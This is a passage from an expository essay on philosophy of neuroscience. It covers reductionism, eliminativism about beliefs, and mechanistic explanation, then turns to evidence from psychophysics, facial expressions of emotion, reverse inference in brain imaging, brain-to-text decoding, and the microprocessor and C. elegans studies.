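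- Explanatory reduction is the claim that the workings of the parts explain what the whole does.
- Intertheoretical reduction is the claim that a more inclusive theory can take over the work of another, as neurophysiology might take over from psychology.

Mayr thought only constitutive reduction was fairly uncontroversial. Davidson accepted something like it but denied that psychology reduces to physics. Mace and colleagues add methodological reduction, the policy of learning about a system by intervening on its smaller parts. A researcher can follow this policy without believing that the parts alone explain the whole.

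These claims are easy to confuse. Gold and Stoljar, in *A Neuron Doctrine in the Philosophy of Neuroscience*, examine the view that a successful theory of the mind will belong solely to neuroscience. They call this view the neuron doctrine, a name that originally referred to the discovery that the brain consists of separate cells. A short argument seems to prove the view. The mind is the brain, and neuroscience is the science of the brain, so neuroscience is the science of the mind.

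Gold and Stoljar reply that the doctrine has two versions. On the trivial version, "neuroscience" covers everything researchers use to understand the brain, including psychological concepts. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to discard psychology. On the radical version, neuroscience means the biology of the nervous system alone, and psychology is a stopgap. The neuroscientist David Hubel seemed to have this in mind in 1974, when he expected brain research to supersede the parts of psychology that seek answers "by indirect means". Gold and Stoljar think the doctrine looks both obvious and exciting only because people confuse the two versions.

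The short argument does not establish the radical version, as Fodor's example of money shows. Every payment is a physical event, but that doesn't make physics a substitute for economics, which groups payments by their role in exchange. Someone who thinks neuroscience will replace psychology therefore has to show that psychology's groupings are bad.

### How one theory replaces another

In *Mind-brain reduction*, Patricia Churchland (1982) tries to show that brain mechanisms are the real explanation of behaviour. She begins with the history of science and treats reduction as a relation between theories. An old theory reduces to a new one when we can pair the old theory's terms with expressions in the new theory, and derive from the new theory something that closely resembles the old theory's laws. We can then explain why the old theory worked as well as it did.

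Her simplest example is the law that relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of a gas:

*PV* = *nRT*

Here *n* is the amount of gas and *R* is a constant. From the laws of mechanics, and some assumptions such as that molecules are perfectly elastic, physicists can derive a similar equation:

*PV* = (2*N*/3)(*mv*²/2)

*N* is the number of molecules, and *mv*²/2 is their average kinetic energy, which is their energy of motion. The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal, and therefore:

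*T* = (2*N*/3*nR*)(*mv*²/2)

The ratio of *N* to *n* is the same for every gas, so the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. In this case the old theory remains almost unchanged, and physicists can say what temperature in a gas is.

Most reductions are less tidy, and in some the old theory disappears. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric. When they came to explain it by energy instead, they concluded that caloric did not exist, rather than identifying it with something in the new theory. Ancient astronomers believed that a crystal sphere enclosed the earth and that they could see it turning at night. Newton's theory included no such sphere, so the astronomers had been wrong even about what they were observing.

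These cases give Churchland an answer to arguments like Davidson's. If Davidson is right that no strict laws pair beliefs with brain states, beliefs will not fit into neuroscience as neatly as temperature fits into mechanics. But no laws pair caloric with kinetic energy either, and caloric turned out not to exist. A reductionist can therefore accept Davidson's conclusion and treat it as a sign that belief is the wrong concept.

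Churchland thinks that our everyday explanations of behaviour amount to a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. We predict that a bus driver will stop because he hears the bell, believes that a passenger wants to get off, and wants to let the passenger off. She grants that this works well in ordinary life, but has several complaints about it as a theory of the mind:

- It cannot explain sleep, learning, mental illness, or how people store and recall information.
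- It has hardly improved since Plato, whereas biology has made enormous progress.
- It identifies beliefs by sentences, as in "she believes that it will rain", and treats thinking as a series of logical steps between them. This fits badly with infants and animals, which act intelligently without language. She finds it unlikely that human intelligence has entirely different causes from a baboon's.

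Churchland concludes that neuroscience might eventually replace folk psychology, and that people might learn to describe themselves in neuroscientific terms. The view that beliefs and desires, as we now conceive them, do not exist is called eliminative materialism, or eliminativism. Churchland treats replacement as a real possibility but leaves the outcome to research. She does not want anyone to stop talking about beliefs before there is a better theory. She thinks neuroscientists will need the old concepts in the meantime, and that studying the brain purely from the bottom up would be "pure exasperating folly".

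### Whether beliefs could turn out not to exist

An obvious objection is that eliminativists refute themselves, since they seem to believe that there are no beliefs. Churchland answers that we have to state any doubt about a theory in the words we have. People who doubted that living things contained a special vital force could not yet say what should replace it, but their doubts were coherent. Others object that introspection shows us our own beliefs. She replies that a theory shapes how we see our own minds, just as one shaped how the ancients saw the sky.

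These replies show that eliminativism could be true, but her evidence that it is true is weaker. Folk psychology's failure to explain sleep counts against it only if it is supposed to explain sleep. The reason it has not changed since Plato might be that people had already worked out most of what it is good for. The complaint about sentences is more serious, but it applies only to one account of what beliefs are. Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions can attribute them to a baboon without supposing there are sentences in its brain.

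In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a more specific argument. They pointed out that we treat beliefs as separate states, any of which can cause an action while the others play no part. For example, we say that the woman took the umbrella because she expected rain, although she also believed that it belonged to her neighbour. They then trained a small artificial neural network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. No component corresponded to a single sentence, because the same connections stored all sixteen. It therefore seemed to make no sense to ask which piece of stored information had produced a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this network, people do not have beliefs of the kind that folk psychology describes.

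One reply is that beliefs might show up as patterns in a network's activity even if the network doesn't store each belief in its own connections, and researchers now look for such patterns in language models. Another is that beliefs need not be separate inner states. For Ryle and Dennett, a woman expects rain if she behaves, and would behave, in certain ways. She could do so even if her brain stores everything in the same connections. But someone who gives this reply still has to explain why the rain, and not the neighbour, is her reason for taking the umbrella. Davidson's answer was that her expectation of rain caused her to take it, which is harder to understand if no particular part or pattern in her brain is that expectation.

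Stich, who had defended eliminativism since 1983, later gave it up. According to Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, William Lycan's objections about how words refer to things changed his mind. When astronomers gave up the crystal sphere, they still believed in stars. They decided that people had been talking about stars all along but had been wrong about them. Brain research might similarly show that beliefs are very different from what we imagined, without showing that nobody has any. We cannot tell from Churchland's examples from the history of science whether beliefs will turn out to be more like the sphere or the stars.

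Dewhurst thinks that eliminativists and defenders of belief such as Fodor were both wrong to assume that folk psychology is meant to describe in detail how cognition works. Dewhurst proposes that it describes whole persons. On this view, we use it to interpret, predict and explain what people do by attributing dispositions to them, without claiming anything about their inner mechanisms.

Brain-imaging studies have linked one small region, the left posterior lateral fusiform, with recognising written words, with the visual features of animals, and with information from sight and touch in general. In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested describing its function as "sensorimotor integration", though critics found this too broad to explain anything. On Dewhurst's view, these findings don't undermine the concept of reading, because "reading" names something people do, such as following a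 bus timetable, rather than the function of one brain region. A person who can do this can read, whatever brain mechanisms are involved.

This protects folk psychology from the discovery that its categories do not match regions of the brain, but perhaps not from every discovery. If we learned that a person's replies all came from a table like the one in Block's machine, many of us would doubt that she had beliefs, even if she behaved as usual. So folk psychology may imply nothing detailed about how brains work and still rule out some ways that they might work.

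### Explaining behaviour by intervening on cells

Reductionists can argue from experiments without settling whether beliefs exist. Mace and colleagues attribute this approach to the philosopher John Bickle. In optogenetics, researchers use light to switch selected nerve cells on or off and observe how the animal behaves. When its behaviour changes as they predicted, Bickle takes this as support for explaining the behaviour in terms of cells and molecules. In his view, such explanations succeed to the extent that causal evidence supports them.

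Other philosophers defend explanation by mechanisms without giving priority to the smallest parts. William Bechtel defines a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what those parts do and how they are organised, so an account of the parts alone would leave out their organisation. Carl Craver describes experiments that connect levels, for instance by activating cells and measuring behaviour. On this view, the higher level helps explain what the cells are doing there.

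Experiments on cells are also harder to interpret than they look. Researchers usually silence a cell to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and activate it to test whether it is sufficient. Parker shows how even perfectly precise tests of this kind can mislead. If a second cell takes over when the first is silenced, the first will seem unnecessary even though it normally produces the behaviour.

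Feedback creates further problems. Suppose that cell A excites cell B, which produces the behaviour, and cell C, which inhibits B. B also excites A. An experimenter who stimulates C would expect B to become quieter and stay quiet. But the following can happen:

1. C inhibits B more strongly, so B becomes less active.
2. B therefore excites A less.
3. A then excites C less, so C inhibits B less.
4. B becomes more active again and excites A, and the cycle starts over.

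The experimenter sees B's activity rise and fall, although C only ever inhibits B. We can follow this in a circuit of three cells, but it would be much harder to spot in a real brain. Parker's point is that a claim about what one cell contributes depends on knowing a great deal about the rest of the circuit, not that cellular detail is irrelevant.

Mace and colleagues object to Bickle on other grounds. They think researchers can learn what causes what among cells without explaining any behaviour. For example, someone who knows that a car stops when she removes a certain wire knows very little about how the car works, even though people often explain an event by naming its cause.

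### Studying behaviour first

Krakauer and colleagues make this distinction between causes and understanding the centre of their case against a "reductionist bias". They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. A barn owl that locates sounds in the dark illustrates all of them:

- At the level of computation, we ask what problem the system solves. The owl has to work out which direction a sound comes from.
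- At the level of the algorithm, we ask what procedure it follows. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, so the owl can use the difference in time.
- At the level of implementation, we ask which physical parts carry out the procedure.

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for nerve cells to work out the direction of a sound. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths towards a row of cells, and each cell fires only when both signals reach it together. If a sound reaches the left ear first, the signals coincide at a cell with a longer path from the left ear than from the right. The position of the active cell therefore indicates the direction of the sound. Researchers later confirmed much of this in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have recognised what these cells do without first having Jeffress's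 hypothesis.

Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that different physical arrangements can do the same job. It is a long-standing objection to reductionism, since a complete account of the owl's circuit would not tell us how animals in general locate sounds. Reductionists can reply that we should explain owls and gerbils separately, just as temperature is average kinetic energy in a gas but not in every kind of matter, yet is still considered reducible. This reply is reasonable, but we need a description of the shared problem to see that the two circuits do the same thing, and studying either circuit by itself would not provide one.

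Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. His own career partly supports this point. Krakauer and colleagues report that he at first hoped to discover how people learn from errors in movement by examining circuits in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Later experiments on behaviour showed that people adjust to a disturbance through several kinds of learning at once, including deliberate strategies, even though the overall result can look like a single process.

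Research on weakly electric fish shows how behavioural work can correct work on the brain. These fish produce an oscillating electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing how the field changes. When two fish have fields of the same frequency, each shifts its frequency so that they don't jam each other. In the early 1960s, researchers reproduced this response by playing a fish's own signal back to it at a slightly different frequency. This precise control of the behaviour later allowed Walter Heiligenberg to trace the circuit behind it from the senses to the muscles.

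Researchers then kept testing the fish with electrical changes that covered the whole body. They did not realise that prey disturbs a small part of the electric field until others tracked fish hunting in three dimensions and calculated the signals that reached their brains. The fish had been treating the whole-body changes as messages from other fish. When researchers switched to small, local changes, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had not revealed.

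Krakauer and colleagues are most critical of claims about mirror neurons, which researchers discovered in monkeys. These cells fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Some scientists inferred that a monkey uses them to understand what the other is trying to do. Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody had tested separately whether the monkeys understood anything. The same cells might fire when a woman reaches for an umbrella and when she sees her husband reach for one, yet she may have no idea whether he expects rain or is returning it to a neighbour. They add that studies of human patients do not support the idea that we use mirror neurons to understand actions.

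Krakauer and colleagues therefore want careful behavioural work to come before work on the brain in most cases. Their conclusion does not give the same priority to explaining behaviour by reasons. When an owl turns towards a sound, Jeffress's model explains how it finds the direction without referring to the owl's beliefs. Even Marr's question about what problem a system solves concerns the system's function, which the animal need not have in mind.

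Krakauer and colleagues' discussion of Parkinson's disease shows the difference more clearly. Patients move slowly because cells that supply dopamine have died, but Krakauer and colleagues do not think this explains why a shortage of dopamine makes people slow. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that the disease changes how the motor system weighs effort against accuracy, so that patients lack an implicit motivation to move fast. Researchers then found cells in mice whose activity varied with the vigour of movement, and suppressing those cells reduced vigour. This explanation is psychological, and the research is a good example of starting with behaviour, but the explanation does not give a patient's reasons. A patient may want very much to cross the road quickly and believe that a car is coming, and still move slowly.

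### What brains do and what people do

Someone who says that mirror neurons "understand" an action describes cells in terms we normally apply to a whole animal. Philosophers call this the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who draws on Wittgenstein, accuse many neuroscientists and some philosophers of committing it.

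Bennett and Hacker ask what entitles us to say that someone expects rain. We go by what she says and does, such as looking at the sky and picking up an umbrella. Her brain does none of these things. They conclude that "her brain expects rain" is meaningless rather than false. If it were false, her brain would fail to expect rain, which makes no more sense. No experiment could therefore settle the question. In his foreword to the second edition, the physiologist Denis Noble draws a comparison with the heart. It makes no sense to say that a molecule in the heart pumps blood around the body, because that is the function of the whole circulatory system.

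Dennett replied that since the 1960s he had insisted on distinguishing persons from their parts. He agreed that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense, but he thought we can apply such words to simpler systems in a weaker sense, as when we say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen. We can then explain how a person recognises a face by describing parts that do simpler things, such as detecting edges and comparing shapes. This explains something as long as each part needs less intelligence than the whole it belongs to, down to components so simple that a machine could replace them.

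Both sides are right about some cases. When we say that cells in an owl's brain "detect" that two signals coincide, we mean that the cells fire when the signals arrive together. This extended use of the word is harmless and useful. Nobody gave a similar account of what it means for a mirror neuron to "understand" an action, and the word seemed to explain something only because readers supplied its ordinary meaning. Bennett and Hacker have shown that this mistake is easy to make, but not that we make it whenever we describe a brain in psychological terms. Scientists often give old words new uses, and a new use can be clear even where the old one would not fit.

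### How far the assumption guides research

Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, gave critics some reason to speak of a "reductionist dogma". Parker quotes him as calling all higher-level approaches "suspect until confirmed at the molecular level". Parker also quotes a review of memory research that admitted nobody had proved that a certain lasting change in the connections between nerve cells underlies learning, but added that "few neuroscientists doubt that such proof will eventually be forthcoming".

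Recent work on memory suggests that such confidence was premature. Neuroscientists call the physical basis of a stored memory an engram, and Mace and colleagues compare three views of where to look for it:

| Where the memory might be | Evidence in favour | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The strength of connections between nerve cells | Connections change when animals learn | Researchers chemically reversed the strengthening in rodents and could still bring back a fear memory |
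| Molecules inside cells, such as RNA | RNA from trained sea slugs appears to transfer a simple memory to untrained ones | Nobody has established how cells would read the stored information |
| Groups of cells and the wiring between them | Reactivating the cells produces the learned behaviour | The cells in the group can change while the memory remains |

Experiments on small parts produced the evidence for each of these views, so methodological reduction has been very successful. But someone who sets out to explain memory by its parts still has to decide which parts to choose. Mace and colleagues suggest that there may be no single kind of engram. They propose to define an engram by what it does, as a recurring causal pattern that links a learning event to later behaviour, whatever carries it in a particular case. They also say that no one has yet explained a behaviour purely in terms of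 cells and molecules, but admit that this may be because the research is young, as a reductionist could reply. Biologists have mapped every cell and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans* and still explain its behaviour poorly, which weakens this reply without refuting it.

De Marco (2026), in *The ontological status of behaviour*, describes a period when researchers relied on observing behaviour over a long time. In the early 1920s Ivan Pavlov and Maria Petrova set dogs tasks that some of them could not master, such as telling apart signals that became more and more alike. Some dogs became agitated or withdrawn and stayed that way, a condition Pavlov called experimental neurosis. Howard Liddell later produced similar disturbances in sheep at Cornell University. He followed them from the laboratory into the barn and pasture, and found that some remained unusually watchful and restless for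 months or years. Other experimenters tried frightening dogs with loud noises and explosions, but this often failed to cause lasting symptoms. Without knowing the mechanism, researchers had found evidence that a conflict the animal could not resolve did more harm than a single severe shock.

From the middle of the century, researchers turned to quick standard tests, such as measuring a rodent's anxiety by how often it enters the open arms of a raised maze. De Marco acknowledges that such tests are easier to repeat and compare, and that drug research depended on them, but he complains that behaviour became a mere index of something inside the animal. He argues that describing only the mechanism leaves out the function of brain activity, because a pattern of activity counts as a fear response only in a certain context and with certain consequences. This is a good objection to a description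 that ignores the animal's surroundings and history, but it is less effective against a reductionist who is willing to include them.

Pavlov himself explained the dogs' breakdown as a clash between excitation and inhibition in the brain. He studied behaviour patiently but still looked for the explanation in mechanisms, so the change De Marco describes was not simply a conversion to reductionism. De Marco also calls the present tendency "uneven rather than universal". He finds it mainly in research that aims to dissect circuits and in large-scale drug testing, while a growing number of researchers study animals behaving naturally.

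"Dogma" is therefore too strong a word for neuroscience in general, and it is unfair to Churchland and Bickle, who argue for their views at length. Gold and Stoljar quote many eminent scientists who seem to accept the neuron doctrine, but they note that neuroscientists tend to express such views only in popular or semi-popular writing. A collection of quotations also cannot show how common a view is. The criticism fits better when a researcher finds that a circuit affects a behaviour and writes that it "underlies" or "mediates" the behaviour, as if this added an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues list 19 such verbs and phrases. Their own word, "bias", is fairer, because someone can have this habit and still reject the radical neuron doctrine on reflection.

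## How well outward signs and brain signals reveal mental states

We can use brain activity as evidence of mental states without deciding whether brain mechanisms really explain behaviour. If some pattern in a woman's brain nearly always accompanied an expectation of rain, we could use a scan to find out what she expected, even if her reasons better explained what she did. We might be able to use her face or movements in the same way. Davidson's denial of strict laws is compatible with rules like these that allow exceptions, and researchers have tested many of them.

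### Weights, lights and sounds

Psychologists have had most success with rules about sensation. In 1834 the German physiologist Ernst Weber reported that whether people notice a difference between two weights depends on the ratio of the weights, not on the difference in grams. If *I* is the intensity of a stimulus and Δ*I* is the smallest increase that someone reliably notices, Weber's law is:

Δ*I* / *I* = *k*

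Here *k* is a constant for each kind of stimulus. For lifted weights it is about 0.02, so someone holding 100 grams will notice an extra 2 grams, but someone holding a kilogram won't notice a difference until we add 20 grams.

In 1860 Gustav Fechner used this law to measure sensation itself. He assumed that every just noticeable increase adds the same amount to the sensation. It follows that the strength of a sensation, *S*, grows with the logarithm of the intensity:

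*S* = *c* log(*I* / *I*₀)

*I*₀ is the weakest stimulus the person can detect, and *c* depends on the units. If *k* is 0.02, going from 100 to 200 grams takes 35 noticeable steps, because 1.02³⁵ is about 2. Going from 200 to 400 grams takes another 35. According to Fechner's law, the two increases therefore feel equally large, although the second adds twice as much weight.

Weber's law works well only at medium intensities. With very light weights, dim lights and faint sounds, people need a larger proportional increase to notice a difference than the law predicts, and the law often fails again at very high intensities. With pure tones, the proportion *k* falls slightly as the sound gets louder, even at medium intensities.

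Another problem with Fechner's law is that nobody can observe whether two noticeable steps feel equally large. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to rate with numbers how strong various stimuli seemed. Their ratings of electric shocks rose roughly with the current raised to the power of 3.5, so doubling the current made the shock seem about eleven times as strong. Fechner's law is logarithmic, so it cannot produce such rapid growth. Its defenders can reply that the ratings partly reflect how people use numbers. Either way, we have better evidence about which stimuli people can tell apart than about how strong their sensations are.

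Even an accurate law of this kind leaves something to explain. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that psychological laws are what psychologists call effects. In the McGurk effect, for example, people hear a consonant like the one a speaker's mouth appears to be making. If we cite the effect to explain why a man misheard a word, we are only saying that people generally mishear words this way. Cummins also points out that sailors could predict the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and that Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. Similarly, Weber's law predicts that someone holding a kilogram won't notice an extra 2 grams, but it doesn't explain why.

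Cummins thinks that effects are often most useful for choosing between theories of how something works. For example, two machines might both multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. The first takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the second's speed depends on the number of digits. An investigator could tell them apart by timing them. But someone could build a machine that used the school method, worked out how long repeated addition would have taken, and waited that long before answering. A sign that usually reveals one inner process can therefore come from a different one.

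### Faces and emotions

Many people take a scowl as a sign of anger. Technology companies have sold software that they say detects emotions in faces, and American security agencies have trained officers to look for them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It distinguished how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion from how specific that face is to the emotion. If people always scowled when angry but also scowled whenever they concentrated, scowling would be a reliable expression of anger but not a specific one.

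The most complete figures on reliability came from an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 15 to 25 per cent for individual emotions. The Waisman Center (2019) quotes Barrett as saying that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry, and that at other times they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. Angry people scowl more often than we would expect by chance, but someone who relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most cases.

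Most studies did not report how often people made the same faces without having the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues could not give an overall rate. But some studies have found clear mismatches between face and emotion. A "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is supposed to show real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

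How reliably a scowl indicates anger depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how often people scowl when they are not angry. Suppose a man is angry in 100 of 1,000 encounters and scowls in a quarter of those, or 25. If he also scowls in 5 per cent of the other 900 encounters, that adds 45 scowls, so only 25 of his 70 scowls, or 36 per cent, occur when he is angry. If he scowls in just 1 per cent of the other encounters, the figure is 25 out of 34, or 74 per cent.

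Comparisons between cultures are hard to interpret. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during emotional events. Researchers had shown such people photographs, mostly of posed expressions, and asked what the expressions meant. In studies in the South Pacific between 1969 and 1975, people who had to match a face to an emotion word or a short story usually chose the match the researchers expected. This method makes agreement more likely, because someone choosing from six emotion words cannot answer that the person looks puzzled. When other researchers offered stories about being determined or puzzled, participants readily matched those stories to scowling faces.

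Later studies let people describe the faces in their own words. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, 65 per cent described a scowling face as angry, but the Hadza also often called frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces angry. Americans associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea took it as a threat. In several societies, people often described what the person with the expression was doing, such as "looking", rather than what that person felt.

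In all this research, researchers must already know what people feel. They cannot test whether angry people scowl, for example, without knowing who is angry. Measurements of heart rate and other bodily changes do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another, so researchers usually ask people how they feel, or assume that an insult or a film clip has had the intended effect. The test therefore depends on interpreting people first, as the umbrella rule does.

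The psychologist Paul Ekman and other defenders of basic emotions hold that a few emotions are innate and that each has its own inherited, universal expression. They explain much of the variation by supposing that people learn from their culture when to hide or alter these expressions. This could explain why the expected faces are uncommon, but it would also mean that an observer needs to know what a person has learned to hide before inferring anything from her face. Other researchers in this tradition have proposed more than twenty expressions that involve the voice and body as well as the face. If they are right, studies that looked only for six facial poses may have underestimated how much people express.

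Some of the best evidence for these researchers' view comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, published in 2024. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 videos and reported at least 21 kinds of emotional experience. Viewers' average expressions during a video predicted their average experience very well, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, though many Japanese expressions were subtler. But individuals varied a great deal. If 30 per cent of viewers smile at a funny film and 5 per cent at a sad one, we can easily tell which film an audience of a thousand is watching, but we learn very little from one viewer who isn't smiling.

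Other recent work gives less support to the idea that each emotion has its own facial expression. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) argues that an emotion can have evolved without having a universal expression, because showing others what one feels is not always an advantage. Jealousy and regret, for instance, seem to have no facial expression of their own. Researchers still know too little about when people make facial expressions, partly because they have concentrated on how people perceive them, as *From seeing to showing* (2026) describes.

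### From an active region to a mental process

Researchers who scan brains usually give people a task and observe which regions become active. Many also reason in the opposite direction, from an active region to a mental process, which is called reverse inference. One group found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when mother rats suckled their pups than when rats received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. This does not follow, just as "People who expect rain take umbrellas" does not imply that everyone with an umbrella expects rain.

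It might still be good evidence. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), used Bayes' rule to work out how good. Let *L* mean that a task involves language, and *A* that a certain region is active. The probability that the task involves language, given that the region is active, is:

P(*L* | *A*) = P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) / [P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) + P(*A* | not *L*) P(not *L*)]

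P(*L*) is how likely we thought it was that the task involved language before we looked at the scan. Poldrack estimated the other probabilities for part of Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain that researchers have long associated with language. He used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers:

| | Language task | Other task |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
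| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1 per cent, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5 per cent. If we start out thinking that language is as likely to be involved as not, the probability rises to:

(0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

The odds rise from even to about 2.3 to 1, an increase that statisticians conventionally regard as weak evidence. If we had first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that language was involved, activity in the region would raise it to only 20 per cent.

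These figures are rough. The database recorded what researchers had published, not how often the region is active in people generally, and it sorted mental processes into broad categories such as "language" and "memory". The result also depends on the size of the region. With the 20-millimetre-wide cube Poldrack had used, activity multiplied the odds by 2.3. With a 4-millimetre cube it multiplied them by 4.5, and with a 40-millimetre cube by only 1.7. Poldrack also suggested combining scans with evidence from behaviour. In a study of moral dilemmas, researchers inferred from brain activity that some of the dilemmas engaged people's emotions. This inference was stronger because people also took longer to approve of pushing someone off a bridge to save others, as one would expect if they had to overcome an emotional reaction.

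A more precise estimate would still depend on the assumption that the psychological categories are right. *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist* imagines a researcher who secretly rejects modern psychology and looks for the brain activity that corresponds to Kant's "faculty of judgment". He finds it, because any task activates some part of the brain, and he then builds a complete science of the mind on Kant's concepts. The story stipulates that his science does as well as its rivals, though nobody has shown that a Kantian psychology could. Still, it illustrates why consistent brain activity during a task is poor evidence that we have described the task in the right psychological terms.

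### Decoding words from brain activity

Newer methods look for patterns across many sensors rather than activity in a single region. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, asked 35 volunteers to memorise sentences briefly and type them. They recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces (magnetoencephalography, or MEG) and trained a neural network to reconstruct the sentences. With MEG, the network got about 29 of every 100 characters wrong on average, ranging from 18 for the best participant to 47 for the worst. With electrodes on the scalp, it got 65 wrong on average. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that the MEG error rate is much lower than standard methods of recording from outside the skull have achieved. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2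 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery* gives an accuracy of up to 78 per cent for a later version. That version also uses large language models, so some of its accuracy may come from predicting which words people are likely to write.

Decoders need many examples, preferably from the person whose brain activity they will decode. In *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that decoders carry over poorly from one person to another, which makes training expensive. *LibriBrain100* (2026) includes about 80 hours of recordings from a single person. Since few users would put up with that, its researchers also recorded about 40 minutes from each of 32 other people. Training a model on other recordings first and then adjusting it to each person largely made up for the shortage of data. *The 2026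 PNPL Competition* tests decoders on eight people from whom it provides no training data. Its task is easier than Levy and colleagues', however, because the decoder only has to pick the word someone is hearing from a fixed list.

Decoders also need people to cooperate. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues trained one on about 16 hours of scans from each volunteer, taken while they listened to stories. It could recover the gist of a new story, but it did little better than chance on people it had not been trained on. Volunteers could also defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, lists the recordings of this resistance among the data that researchers can request. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 2+2's *Слова без голосу* (2026), a newer version needs only about an hour of training per person,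 though the person must still lie in a scanner and pay attention.

In most of these experiments, people hear, read or type words, so researchers know the right answer. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) treats inner monologue as a later goal, to be tried once decoding works for reading and listening. Even a perfect decoder of inner speech would not reveal what a person believes. A woman may type "It will rain" because an experimenter asked her to memorise the sentence, or say it to herself as a line from a play, while expecting a dry day. The decoder would correctly identify the proposition but not her attitude to it.

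### Two systems with known wiring

Nobody can record every cell in a human brain. To test whether incomplete data explains these limits, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and could simulate every one while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

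They first imitated brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time, leaving it stuck in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still displayed its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which some games needed when they started and others did not. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might have wrongly concluded that it had transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

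Recordings were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors varied closely with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although none of them directly helped to set it. Whole areas of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of its calculations. Jonas and Kording also used a statistical method that infers influence from whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction.

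They had more success when they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some matched the clock that paces the chip's operations, and one matched the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. But they found these matches by comparing the six with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised. It fetches an instruction, decodes it and passes numbers to an arithmetic unit, which consists of adders made from simpler circuits.

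Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a chip is very different from a brain, and they studied only a few seconds of each game, with nobody playing. They thought they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single calculation, or if they had known to look for adders. The experiment shows that these methods can fail even when the data are complete, but not that they must fail on brains.

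The roundworm *C. elegans* has a fully mapped nervous system of only 302 nerve cells. Biologists have linked some groups of these cells to moving forwards or backwards and others to sleep. Yet Eronen and Bringmann report in *On worms, mirror neurons and explaining human behavior* that nobody can reliably predict from its nervous system what the worm will do. Models based on videos of its movements predict its behaviour better.

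One reason is that activity in the same cell can mean different things at different times. Chemicals released by other cells change how a circuit behaves, which a map of its connections does not show. For example, a cell called AIA is active when the worm moves forward in some conditions and when it stays in one place in others, depending on whether it can smell food. An observer could infer something from AIA's activity only by also knowing about the smell. Eronen and Bringmann make a similar argument about mirror neurons. They also point out that the smallest unit a brain scan can measure contains at least 100,000 nerve cells, over 300 times as many as the whole worm.

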